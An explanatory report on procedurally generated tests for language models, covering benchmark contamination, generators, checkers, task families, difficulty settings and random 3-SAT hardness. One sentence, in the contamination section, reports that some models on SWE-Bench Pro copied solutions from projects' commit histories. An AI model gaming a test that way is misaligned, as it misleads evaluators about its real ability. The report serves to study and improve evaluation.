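# Procedurally generated tests with computed answers: how to build them, check them and read their scores

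## What a generated test is and why evaluators use one

A procedurally generated test takes its problems from a program, called a generator, instead of a fixed list. The generator writes a new problem each time someone runs it, and a second program, the checker, grades the answers. Researchers mostly use such tests on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and mostly for problems that a computer can solve exactly, such as Sudoku, sorting or finding the shortest path through a network. They do so mainly because a model cannot have memorised a problem that did not exist until the generator ran. The model may still have been trained on thousands of similar problems, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting its score.

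### How a public test loses its value

Language models are trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so the questions and answers of a test posted online can end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators call this contamination, and the term also covers close variants of the test problems. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, so its score no longer predicts how well it would do on problems it has not seen.

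SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, is a recent example. Scores on it became a standard part of model launches. Each problem gives the model a real issue report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the repair, and the model has to write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

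OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. When a model seemed to remember a lot, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the task, for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but not a count of affected problems, so we can't tell from this how many points of any score came from memory.

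Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve reliably, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set (the audit did not cover the other 362). Most of the flawed problems had hidden tests that rejected correct repairs or demanded features that the task never mentioned. Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse, because when a test demands something that no reader of the task could guess, a model that has seen the answer has a real advantage. Improvements in the score then start to track exposure to the answers.

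OpenAI recommended a newer test of the same type, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from a ranking because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) treats the retirement of SWE-bench Verified as the most visible example of a problem that researchers had flagged for years.

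Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic word problems from 2021. They then compared each model's scores on GSM8K and the new set, GSM1k. The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. The strongest models of the time showed hardly any drop, and even Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new set.

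Zhang and colleagues also found that models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, as expected if they had memorised it. But the correlation was modest (0.36), with some clear outliers, and the researchers suspect other causes too, such as developers collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. So contamination inflated scores in this case, but it didn't account for most of any model's performance.

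### Three ways to get unseen problems, and what they cost

One option is to keep the test secret. GSM1k started that way and took a lot of work to build. Annotators drafted 2,108 problems, and a second person then solved each one without seeing the intended solution. After that stage 1,419 problems remained, and 1,205 made the final set. Testing a company's private model also makes the test less secret, because the questions have to be sent to that company. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the set by June 2025 at the latest, and it is now publicly available as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. While a test is secret, outsiders cannot check it for the kind of flaws that OpenAI's engineers found. OpenAI now favours privately written tests but concedes that they are resource-intensive.

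Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. MathArena, for example, tests models on problems from recent mathematics olympiads. But the evaluator depends on other people to supply good problems, and scores are hard to compare from one year's contest to the next. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) add in *BeyondBench* that such pools of problems run out and that contamination is still likely.

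Once a generator is written, each extra problem takes almost no work to produce. But generators suit fewer subjects, because programs have to be able to write the problems and tell right answers from wrong ones. A mistake in the generator can also spoil thousands of problems at once. Zhang and colleagues further object that benchmarks that turn existing questions into functions and vary the numbers cover only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. That seems right, and a human-written set is probably better for testing whether a model can do arithmetic word problems in general. A generator is better when an evaluator needs to test repeatedly or control exactly what changes between one problem and the next.

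Besides guarding against leaks, generators let evaluators make tests harder as models improve. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as appearing and falling "with clockwork regularity". A fixed test is no longer useful once every model passes it, but the owner of a generator can produce larger grids or longer proofs.

### From seed to grade

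A small puzzle is enough to show all the parts.

> Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee run a race. Ana beat Ben. Cal finished directly after Ana. Dee beat Ben. Dee finished first. In what order did they finish?

Only the order Dee, Ana, Cal, Ben fits all four clues. Without ties, four runners can finish in 24 orders. Applying the clues in turn, "Ana beat Ben" leaves 12 orders, "Cal finished directly after Ana" leaves 3, "Dee beat Ben" leaves 2, and "Dee finished first" leaves 1.

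The program starts with a **seed**, a number that a formula uses to produce the program's "random" choices. The same seed always leads to the same choices, so two laboratories with the same program, settings and seed get the same puzzle.

The **generator** takes the seed and the settings (say, four runners and four clues) and makes the choices. A simple generator draws a finishing order at random, then picks clues that are true of it. This guarantees that the puzzle has at least one solution, but it may have more. Without the last clue, the order Ana, Cal, Dee, Ben would also fit.

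At this stage, the generator produces a **formal problem**. The puzzle is to find different numbers from 1 to 4 for a, b, c and d, the four runners' finishing positions, such that a < b, c = a + 1, d < b and d = 1. This version contains no English, and it is the one that a solver (a program that works out the answer) reads.

A template then turns the formal problem into **rendered text**, the only part the model receives. For example, "a < b" could become "Ana beat Ben" or "Ana's book stands to the left of Ben's" without changing the mathematics.

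The **reference answer** is the answer the program stores as correct. For the race, a solver can check all 24 orders and keep those that satisfy every constraint. This may take too long for bigger problems, so it helps if the generator started from a known solution.

The last part is the **checker**, which finds the finishing order in the model's reply and decides whether it is right, either by comparing it with the reference answer or by testing it against the clues. Both methods give the same verdict when only one order is possible. When a puzzle has several solutions, comparison with a single reference answer can reject a correct reply. The Sudoku checker in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests a completed grid against the rules of Sudoku and stores no solution. Srivastava and colleagues instead have a solver list every valid answer, and they accept any of them.

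Published definitions group these parts differently. Zeng and colleagues define an environment, which this report calls a task family, as a triple E = (I, P, R) of an input template I, a problem generator P and a verifier R. The generator takes a difficulty level d, and a specific problem is a random draw from P at that level. Srivastava and colleagues define a generator as a function that maps settings and a seed to a problem. Both definitions describe the same process, except that Zeng and colleagues leave the seed implicit in the random draw.

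### Where the method comes from

People who write exams for humans had the problem first. A question is no longer good once many candidates have seen it, and writing new ones is expensive. *Automated Item Generation* cites an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for each question written by hand. A yearly progress test in medical education can need 2,400 questions, according to *Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation*. At that price, they would cost $3.6 million to $6 million.

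Testers turned to automatic item generation, in which software fills in the blanks of an "item model". *The interactive reading task* gives the example X + Y = ?, where X and Y can each be any whole number from 0 to 9, which yields 100 questions. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* points out that generation also lets an examiner produce parallel forms of a test, so that no single group of questions gets overexposed.

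The same field calls the features a generator can vary "radicals" or "incidentals". *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation* defines radicals as structural features that change how hard an item is, and incidentals as surface features that should not matter. In the race puzzle, the number of runners would be a radical and their names would be incidentals. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the same distinction. Its generators for language models have separate parameters for difficulty and style, plus structural ones such as the type of constraint.

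AI researchers began generating tests for a different purpose, to find out which skill a system lacked. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced 20 small tasks, known as bAbI, built on a simulated world like that of a text adventure. The simulation executes commands such as "joe get football" and turns them into sentences, replacing "get" with "picked up" or "grabbed". The answer to "Where is the football?" comes from the state of the simulation, so nobody has to label anything.

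*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) does something similar with pictures. Its generator places between three and ten coloured objects in a scene, draws the scene, and fills in a template to make a question such as "How many red things are there?" A short program attached to the question then counts the red objects in the scene's description. The generator produced nearly a million questions from 90 question families.

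In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, researchers worried that game-playing agents would memorize a few fixed levels. To address this, Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels come from a generator, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual practice as training an agent on the first 200 levels of a game and testing it on the full range of levels.

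The large collections of generators for language models are recent, and most exist for training at least as much as for testing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is a checker's verdict on the model's answer. Generators suit this well because they supply endless problems that can be graded automatically. Stojanovski and colleagues offer more than 100 generators, and Zeng and colleagues offer 400. *TRON* (2026) has 520 for problems with images, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generated problems as ordinary training text. Evaluators who use the same task families as a test may therefore be testing models that have trained on them.

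### What "contamination-resistant" can mean

Developers often call their generated tests contamination-resistant or contamination-free. They may mean that the exact instances are new, that the templates are new, or that the kind of problem is new. Generation by itself ensures at most that the instances are new.

A generator will repeat problems if it can make too few different ones. This limits the claim by Stojanovski and colleagues that generation "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. Suppose the race generator always uses the same four names and has three kinds of clue: "X beat Y", "X finished directly after Y" and "X finished first". Exactly 10 such clues are true for any finishing order, so there are 210 ways to choose four of them. With 24 possible orders, the generator can make at most 5,040 puzzles, including those whose clues fit more than one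 order. An evaluator who asks for 10,000 will get repeats, however many seeds there are. In CLEVR, 17,335 test questions also appear word for word in the training set, although they are about different pictures.

Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the chance of an exact match between a test instance and the training data is below one in a thousand, because each task has more than 10^15 possible instances and a training corpus has fewer than 10^12. The reasoning is sound if the 10^15 instances are all different problems, but the figure counts combinations of settings and seeds, and two seeds can produce the same puzzle. For two task families, they say only that the number of instances exceeds 10^12, and at that size the same calculation gives no useful bound. The estimate also doesn't account for a developer running the public generator with the evaluator's seed.

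The claim that a model can handle new templates is stronger, and testing it requires someone to write them, because more seeds only produce new versions of the existing ones. Familiar wording and format can raise scores considerably. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared language models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for the computation used to train each. On two older benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead, but they led by 11 to 12 percentage points when the researchers recast the same questions as multiple choice. The content had not changed, so the newer models were presumably better at the format.

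The strongest claim is that the kind of problem is new, and the same study shows why this is a separate issue from leakage. On GSM8K, newer models scored 17 points higher than older ones. The researchers then gave all 53 models the same extra training on arithmetic word problems, and the gap disappeared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this effect "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Practice on questions of the same type is enough to cause it, even if no test question has leaked, so fresh instances don't prevent it. GSM1k, for example, had new instances and new wording from human writers, but its problems were still grade-school arithmetic.

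Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their protection covers only memorised instances, and they say that a model which learns a general method from similar problems has learned something real. That position is fair if the aim is to find out whether a model can solve Sudoku, but it is much harder to defend if a Sudoku score is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, especially since they report in slides for a 2026 conference that fine-tuning on their generator raised models' scores on unseen seeds.

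## Choosing a task and a way to know the answer

Stojanovski and colleagues, who made the Reasoning Gym library, concede that subjects that need a lot of knowledge or creativity are hard to turn into generated tests. They also prefer tasks with many possible answers. A model that guesses the finishing order of the four runners has a 1 in 24 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 2 if the question is whether Ana beat Ben.

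### The main task families

Most of the tasks below come from Reasoning Gym, *Reasoning Core* and BeyondBench (Srivastava and colleagues). The simulator in the last row comes from *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026).

| Task family | What the model must do | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and algebra | Work out an expression, or solve equations for one unknown | The generator computes the value, or picks the solution first and builds equations that fit it |
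| Logic | Say whether some premises prove a conclusion, rule it out or leave it open | A theorem prover, which searches for formal proofs |
| Constraint puzzles | Fill in a Sudoku, or place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another | A constraint solver, which searches for arrangements that obey the rules |
| Graphs and planning | Find the shortest path through a network, or a series of actions that reaches a goal | A search algorithm finds the path; for plans, a simulator carries out the model's actions |
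| Program execution | Predict what a short program prints | The program's actual output |
| Games | Choose the best move, or say whether a player can force a win | A search through the possible continuations |
| Search in long texts | Find one relevant statement among many, or name the items missing from a long list | The generator planted the statement or removed the items |
| Simulated scientific data | Answer a question about a folder of data files, or say that the data cannot answer it | Code with access to the simulator calculates the answer |

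The labels for groups of tasks differ between collections. Reasoning Gym, for example, puts a small Sudoku under games and the search for a "needle" in a long text under algorithms. *Reasoning Core* calls its own groups descriptive and does not claim that they are separate skills, which seems the right way to treat the groups in every collection.

Simulated data extend the method beyond puzzles. In Bentham and Srikumar's simulator, a small language model generates a research project, its variables and the Python functions that relate them. The seed then fixes every value in every file. A question might ask for the median glucose level in certain files and rows, and code computes that median from the same files the model being tested can open. If no rows match, the correct response is that the question has no answer. Experts from 6 of the simulator's 22 scientific fields judged the files plausible.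 But the answers are true only of the simulated data, so the test measures data analysis and not knowledge of nature.

Bentham and Srikumar also had language models reword the template questions, which can make the computed answer wrong for the new question. In one example, the template asks for files where the pH is 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0. The reworded version asks for acidity that "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0", which would also include 4.5. GPT-5.4 answered 49.2% of the template questions correctly, 48.0% when one model had reworded them and 39.1% when another had. Bentham and Srikumar report that the quality of the rewording varied a lot, so at least part of the larger drop probably comes from bad questions.

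### Sampling a problem and solving it

The most direct way to get an answer is to draw a random problem, run a solver on it and store the result. For the race, the generator would draw four clues from the 28 possible: 12 of the form "X beat Y", 12 of the form "X finished directly after Y" and 4 of the form "X finished first". The solver would test all 24 orders, and the generator would keep the puzzle if exactly one order fits.

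Of the 20,475 ways to choose four clues from 28, about 81% are contradictory, 5% fit several orders and only 14% fit exactly one, so the generator needs about seven attempts for each usable puzzle. This hardly matters with four runners, but larger problems can waste more attempts. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *PuzzleClone* that hard puzzles were rare among their random variants, because larger and more constrained puzzles were more likely to have no solution.

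For some tasks, the correct answer can be that no solution exists. Reasoning Gym's shortest-path generator blocks each cell of a grid with a default probability of 40% and then looks for a route. If there is none, the correct answer is "infeasible". The equation systems in *Reasoning Core* can likewise have "No solution" or "Multiple solutions" as the answer. BeyondBench skips any instance without a solution, which is simpler but doesn't test whether a model can recognise an impossible problem.

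The main drawback is the computing time required. *Reasoning Core* relies on outside solvers such as theorem provers, whose running times vary so much that the system has to detect and kill stalled runs. Ten million mostly easy examples took about three days on 48 processor threads, or about 1.2 seconds of one thread's time per example. One million examples from a harder mix took just as long, which is ten times as long per example.

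### Choosing the solution first

If the generator picks the finishing order first, as the simple race generator did, its clues never contradict each other. There are 210 possible sets of four true clues for the order Dee, Ana, Cal, Ben, and 119 of them allow only that order, so 57% of draws are usable, compared with 14% before.

The other 43% have at least one more solution, and the generator has to look for it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a study of how many instructions a model can obey together, used a generator that did not ensure each puzzle had only one solution. The clues allowed several valid solutions in 106 of 189 logic-grid puzzles, and the checker marked models wrong when they found a valid solution other than the stored one.

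*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tests whether models give in when a user insists on a wrong answer, has a better recipe for logic grids:

1. Draw a solution at random.
2. Add true clues until only one solution fits.
3. Delete every clue that the puzzle can lose without gaining a second solution.

In the race example, the second step could add the clues "Ana beat Ben", "Cal finished directly after Ana", "Dee beat Ben" and "Dee finished first". After the fourth clue, only one order is possible. The third step then deletes "Dee beat Ben", because "Dee finished first" already implies it, and the finished puzzle has three clues.

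This recipe still needs a solver to confirm that there is no second solution. Some constructions guarantee the answer without a solver. *Reasoning Core* makes a graph with exactly one loop by adding one edge to a simple path, and it makes equation systems by choosing whole-number solutions and then mixing the equations together.

A solution chosen in advance may not be the best one. If a generator scrambles a sliding-tile puzzle with 20 random moves, reversing those moves solves it, but a shorter solution may exist. A question that asks for the shortest solution still needs a solver. Building a problem around its answer can also leave traces of the answer in the text.

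For the race, the two methods differ only in speed, as long as both draw exactly four clues and discard every puzzle that doesn't have exactly one solution. Both then produce the same 2,856 puzzles, each equally often. The three-step recipe produces a different mix because its number of clues varies.

### Turning an existing problem into a template

A third approach starts from a problem with a known answer. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with problems from mathematics and science tests. Suppose Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, and the question is how many she has left. A language model writes a template with slots for the names and numbers, a generator that fills the slots sensibly (Alice can't give away more apples than she has), and a program that subtracts one number from the other. *VeRA* calls this program a verifier, but it computes the reference answer and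 does not read the tested model's reply.

The system checks the answer program against the original problem. Given 5 and 2, the program must return 3. If it doesn't, the system rejects the whole package and asks the language model to try again, up to 20 times. The first attempt passed for all 1,319 problems in the test portion of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Of 100 much harder contest problems, 63 passed on the first attempt and 89 within the limit. The system only reworded the other 11.

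Converting the GSM8K problems cost about $100, or 8 cents each. Converting 270 contest problems cost about $3,000, or $11 each. Once a problem is converted, making new instances of it requires no language model.

But the check covers only one set of numbers. A program that added 1 to the number of apples given away would also return 3 for Alice, but would be wrong for most other numbers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some incorrect packages may get through and recommend random tests and spot checks. So an evaluator should solve at least a few generated variants independently before trusting the rest.

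The variants can also differ in difficulty. One original problem asks how many ways there are to place coloured chips on a 5-by-5 grid under certain rules. *VeRA* counts the same problem on a 1-by-2 grid as an equivalent variant, though anyone can list the possibilities for that grid by hand.

PuzzleClone does more of this work by hand. Xiong and colleagues took 86 puzzles from competitions, books and existing tests, and encoded each one in a formal language, specifying its variables, its constraints and how both can change. A general-purpose constraint solver finds the answers for 72 of the puzzles, and custom code finds them for the other 14. Before generating variants of a puzzle, the system fills in the original values and confirms that it gets the known answer.

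Using a constraint solver removes one source of error because nobody has to write a formula for the answer. An encoding mistake can still go unnoticed if it doesn't affect the original puzzle. Xiong and colleagues then generated about 1,000 variants of each puzzle and removed duplicates. They compared the logical content and ignored names, so a puzzle about Ana counted as a repeat of the same puzzle about Zoe. This left 83,657 puzzles. Most duplicates were easy puzzles, which have fewer possible variations.

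### Storing no answer

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 12, 5, 4 and 3, one way to reach 25 is 12 − 5 = 7, then 4 × 7 = 28, then 28 − 3 = 25. The checker in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) tests whether every calculation is correct, whether each given number appears at most once and whether the last result equals the target. It doesn't need a stored answer, and it accepts any valid route.

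*Reasoning Core* checks several kinds of answer in the same way. It executes plans, verifies proofs with a proof system and runs tests on programs that the model writes.

Checking an answer against the rules can take much less computation than listing every valid answer. BeyondBench uses this kind of check for its queens puzzle, which has 92 solutions on an 8-by-8 board and 14,200 on a 12-by-12 board. To check a proposed board, a program only has to confirm that no two queens attack each other.

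This method has two main limits. A checker alone can't guarantee that a problem has a solution, so the generator should start from a solution or run a solver. Some answers also include no evidence for a checker to test. If the question is how many finishing orders fit the clues, the program has to count them itself. Similarly, a checker can confirm that a path reaches its destination, but it needs the length of the shortest path to determine whether a shorter one exists.

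### What Reasoning Gym and BeyondBench contain

Reasoning Gym is designed for breadth, with generators in ten categories: 32 for algorithms, 18 for games, 14 for recognising patterns and rules ("cognition"), 11 for arithmetic, 7 for logic, 6 each for algebra and graphs, 4 for geometry, and 2 each for code and for continuing sequences. An average over all the generators would give algorithms 16 times the weight of code. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, would give a more balanced score.

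The parameters control a problem's difficulty, style or structure. In a puzzle about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, difficulty parameters set the number of islanders and the complexity of their statements. A stylistic parameter can change "knights" and "knaves" to "sages" and "fools". Structural parameters change the form of a problem, such as its number of dimensions. These categories can overlap. Stojanovski and colleagues list proof depth as structural, though a deeper proof is presumably harder too. Each instance comes with its solution and difficulty settings, so an evaluator can see how scores change with each setting.

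BeyondBench has fewer tasks and groups them by how fast the work grows with problem size. It has 29 easy tasks (such as sums, counts and medians), 5 medium tasks on number sequences, and 10 hard tasks (including Sudoku and graph colouring). Its 117 variations all belong to the medium and hard tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues label the hard group NP-complete, a class of problems with no known fast method for large instances. The label doesn't fit every task in the group. One task is to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations, which has a fast method that BeyondBench itself uses to verify answers. Small instances of NP-complete problems can also be quick to solve. BeyondBench's logic formulas have between 3 and 8 true-or-false variables, so a solver never has to try more than 256 combinations.

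*Reasoning Core* has fewer generators than Reasoning Gym but varies more within each one. Reasoning Gym has a separate generator for the Tower of Hanoi, while *Reasoning Core* generates new planning problems in which even the possible actions and their effects are random. A model therefore benefits less from having learned one familiar puzzle. A fixed puzzle is easier to interpret, though, because readers know what solving it involves.

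### Generators written by language models

People wrote most of the early generators by hand, and hand-written code can be faulty. An audit in *Reasoning Core* confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks. Language models can now write generators much faster, which makes it more important to know how to test generators.

Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, studied this for planning problems. PDDL is the standard language for describing such problems. It defines the possible actions but not which starting positions make sense. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, nothing in the description forbids a block that sits on top of itself. So Müller and colleagues wrote tests for legal instances by hand. They gave a language model the description and the tests, asked it for a generator and sent back a report of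 the failures so that it could try again. They sorted the expected bugs into four classes:

- **Code bugs:** the generator crashes or takes too long.
- **Instance-file bugs:** standard software can't read the problem, or the problem has the wrong number of objects.
- **Quality bugs:** the starting position already meets the goal, or a quick estimate shows that the goal is out of reach.
- **Constraint bugs:** the problem breaks the hand-written rules, or an extra restriction that the user asked for.

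Quality and constraint bugs are more dangerous for an evaluator than crashes and unreadable files, which are easy to notice. A problem with a quality or constraint bug looks normal, and the only symptom may be a strange score.

The team made 20 generators, two for each of ten planning domains, one with extra restrictions and one without. Each took ten minutes to make, and together they cost about $4. In the final round of testing, every instance from the selected generators passed. That is impressive for small, cheap models (GPT-5.4-nano for most domains), but passing doesn't prove that a problem has a solution because, as Müller and colleagues point out, the quick estimate detects only some impossible problems.

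Success at the usual test sizes of 15 to 60 objects did not always carry over to larger ones either. At an average of 1,125 objects, the generators without extra restrictions still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but one restricted generator succeeded only 43% of the time. Every instance has to pass the tests before anyone uses it, so these failures usually reduce the number of problems rather than let bad ones through.

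A generator could pass all these tests by returning the same correct problem every time. To prevent this, the reports to the language model also described how much the instances varied. Without extra restrictions, the model-written generators produced more varied problems than hand-written generators from a planning competition in six of the ten domains. The hand-written Blocksworld generator, for instance, tended to produce positions with few towers. The model-written generator for Floortile did worse than the hand-written one, partly because it only used one robot.

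The new generators recreated all the medium-sized competition problems in two minutes. An earlier method, which has a solver construct each instance from formal rules, took 43 hours to produce fewer than half of them.

Other projects try to avoid hand-written tests. *VeRA* also creates harder versions of existing problems, for which no known answer exists. Cheng and colleagues show a judge model the computed answer twice and slightly wrong answers three times, and keep the problem if the judge is right at least four times out of five. PhD students checked 50 variants and found that this rule accepted one bad variant and rejected three good ones. Requiring five out of five removed the bad one but rejected 14 good ones. With a sample of 50, the true share of bad variants that get through could be between almost zero and about 10%. The judge also limits how hard the problems can get, because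 it has to recognise a correct answer.

In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let language models invent whole task families, and went from 400 families to 953 in two rounds. Several separately written solvers vote on each answer. Other models then try to solve the problem by writing code, given only its text. The system rejects the problem if too few of them reach the same answer. This second check can expose text that leaves out something the solvers had access to. The vote is weaker evidence, since solvers written by similar models may share a mistake. Müller and colleagues' hand-written tests avoid that problem, but someone has to write them for each new domain.

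## Setting difficulty, answer length and access to tools

A test can't rank models if they all score 100% or all score zero, so generators have difficulty settings. How much text a model may write and whether it can run code can matter just as much as difficulty. Each of these can change a score by tens of points.

### What a difficulty setting changes

In the race puzzle, a setting could change any of these:

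- the size, meaning the number of runners (eight can finish in 40,320 orders instead of 24)
- the number of steps, meaning how many clues the model has to combine
- the branching, meaning how many possibilities stay open along the way ("Ana finished first" rules out more orders than "Ana beat Ben")
- the distractors, such as clues that are true but add nothing
- the length of the text, for example a longer story around the same clues

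A larger puzzle isn't always harder. Suppose a puzzle has eight runners and seven clues of the form "X finished directly after Y", which link all eight in a chain. A reader can follow the chain to get the order, so this puzzle may well be easier than one with five runners and vaguer clues.

If a generator raises several settings at once, a drop in accuracy can't be traced to any one of them. The hard version of polynomial multiplication in Reasoning Gym has more polynomials than the easy version, more terms in each, higher powers and much larger numbers. A model that fails may be losing track of terms, or it may be bad at multiplying large numbers.

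Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, built a generator that controls more of these factors separately. The model reads facts and rules such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal" and picks the one candidate conclusion that follows. The settings are the depth of the proof, the number of candidates and the logical words that rules may use ("and", "not", "or", "for all"). The generator builds a full proof for every candidate, then breaks all but one of the proofs by removing or negating one randomly chosen piece of each. It also adds a few irrelevant rules.

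The researchers then trained models on these problems and counted the training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy. The count grew roughly as D^γ, where D is the proof depth and γ was 1.05 when the rules used only "if-then" and 2.60 when they used all the logical words. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as many training steps in the simplest logic and about six times as many in the richest. This result measures training effort rather than test accuracy, but it suggests that an evaluator should vary each setting alone and then try some combinations.

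Even here, proof depth isn't fully separated from text length, because a deeper proof needs more facts and rules. An evaluator could pad the shallow problems with irrelevant rules until the lengths match, but then the number of distractors would differ. Running both versions would show whether length or the number of distractors matters more.

### Random 3-SAT: when bigger is easier

A 3-SAT problem has variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A clause is satisfied if at least one of its three parts holds. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

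*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that randomly generated formulas, which had often seemed surprisingly easy, are hard with the right settings. The ratio of clauses to variables matters most. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) reports that a standard solver solves most formulas very quickly below a ratio of about 3 and finds them only moderately hard above about 6. In between, formulas are far harder, with a peak near the ratio at which half of them have a solution. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) puts that ratio at about 4.267.

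A short calculation helps to explain the peak. Three variables have eight possible combinations of true and false, and only one of them violates a given clause, so a random assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. For 50 variables, this gives:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions |
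|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 billion |
| 213 | 4.26 | 500 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.000000007 |

A formula with 50 variables and 100 clauses has so many solutions that a solver rarely has to undo a choice. With 400 clauses, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the solver can soon show that there is no solution. With 213, about half of the formulas have no solution (the other half account for the average of 500 solutions), and the solver often makes many choices before it reaches a contradiction. A formula with 100 variables and 200 clauses is therefore usually easier than one with 50 variables and 213 clauses, despite having twice as many variables.

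A generator that adds variables without adding clauses can make its problems larger but easier. BeyondBench uses 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses. If it draws these independently, the ratio of clauses to variables could be anywhere from 0.6 to 6.7. To study the effect of size, an evaluator should hold that ratio constant.

### Hard for a solver, hard for a model

Problems that are hard for solvers may not be hard for language models. Hazra and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 formulas of up to 10 variables, presented as menu puzzles. Each person in a puzzle likes or dislikes certain dishes, and the model had to find a menu that suited everyone or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, did much better but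 also struggled there. The researchers conclude that this kind of hardness explains drops in accuracy better than size or depth alone.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, did not find that pattern at 75 variables. They generated 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so they scored close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where almost all formulas have a solution, and close to zero from 5.0 upwards, where almost none do. This drop mostly shows how often the models' default answer was right, although on a graph it would look like a steep rise in difficulty.

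To fix this, Zhang, Chen and Chen paired each formula that has no solution with a solvable version made by one small edit. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores 50% under ordinary scoring and zero under this rule. Models without special training in reasoning typically got less than 20% of pairs right at 25 variables and above, while GPT-5 got 79% at 25. GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, which has two parts per clause and a fast general method, so the number of variables alone is again a poor measure of difficulty.

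*SATURN* (2025) argues that a model working by trial and checking has little extra difficulty where solver effort peaks, and that text length and the number of possible solutions also matter. The two experiments may be compatible. A formula with 10 variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, few enough for a model to seriously try searching them, while most models probably weren't searching at all at 75 variables. Solver effort is a sensible first estimate of difficulty, but evaluators need to check it against models' results.

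*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) compared several predictors of how often models solved a puzzle, using 300 logic puzzles made by people. The number of moves in the solution explained only 9% of the variation, the kind of puzzle explained 24%, and how much a standard compression program could shrink the solution explained 39%. Repetitive solutions compress well, and a model can presumably continue a pattern more easily than make a new decision at each step. Evaluators could also measure the compressibility of solutions to generated puzzles.

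### Reasoning Gym's easy and hard settings

In 2025, Stojanovski and colleagues ran models on an easy and a hard version of the Reasoning Gym tasks. From the easy version to the hard one, OpenAI's o3-mini's scores fell by 71.9 percentage points on code, 33.8 on graphs, 33.1 on geometry and 25.6 on algorithms. DeepSeek-R1's fell by 61.8, 29.6, 11.8 and 27.9 points respectively. The researchers took these drops as a sign of "shallow competencies" and suggested that models may apply solution templates without having robust strategies.

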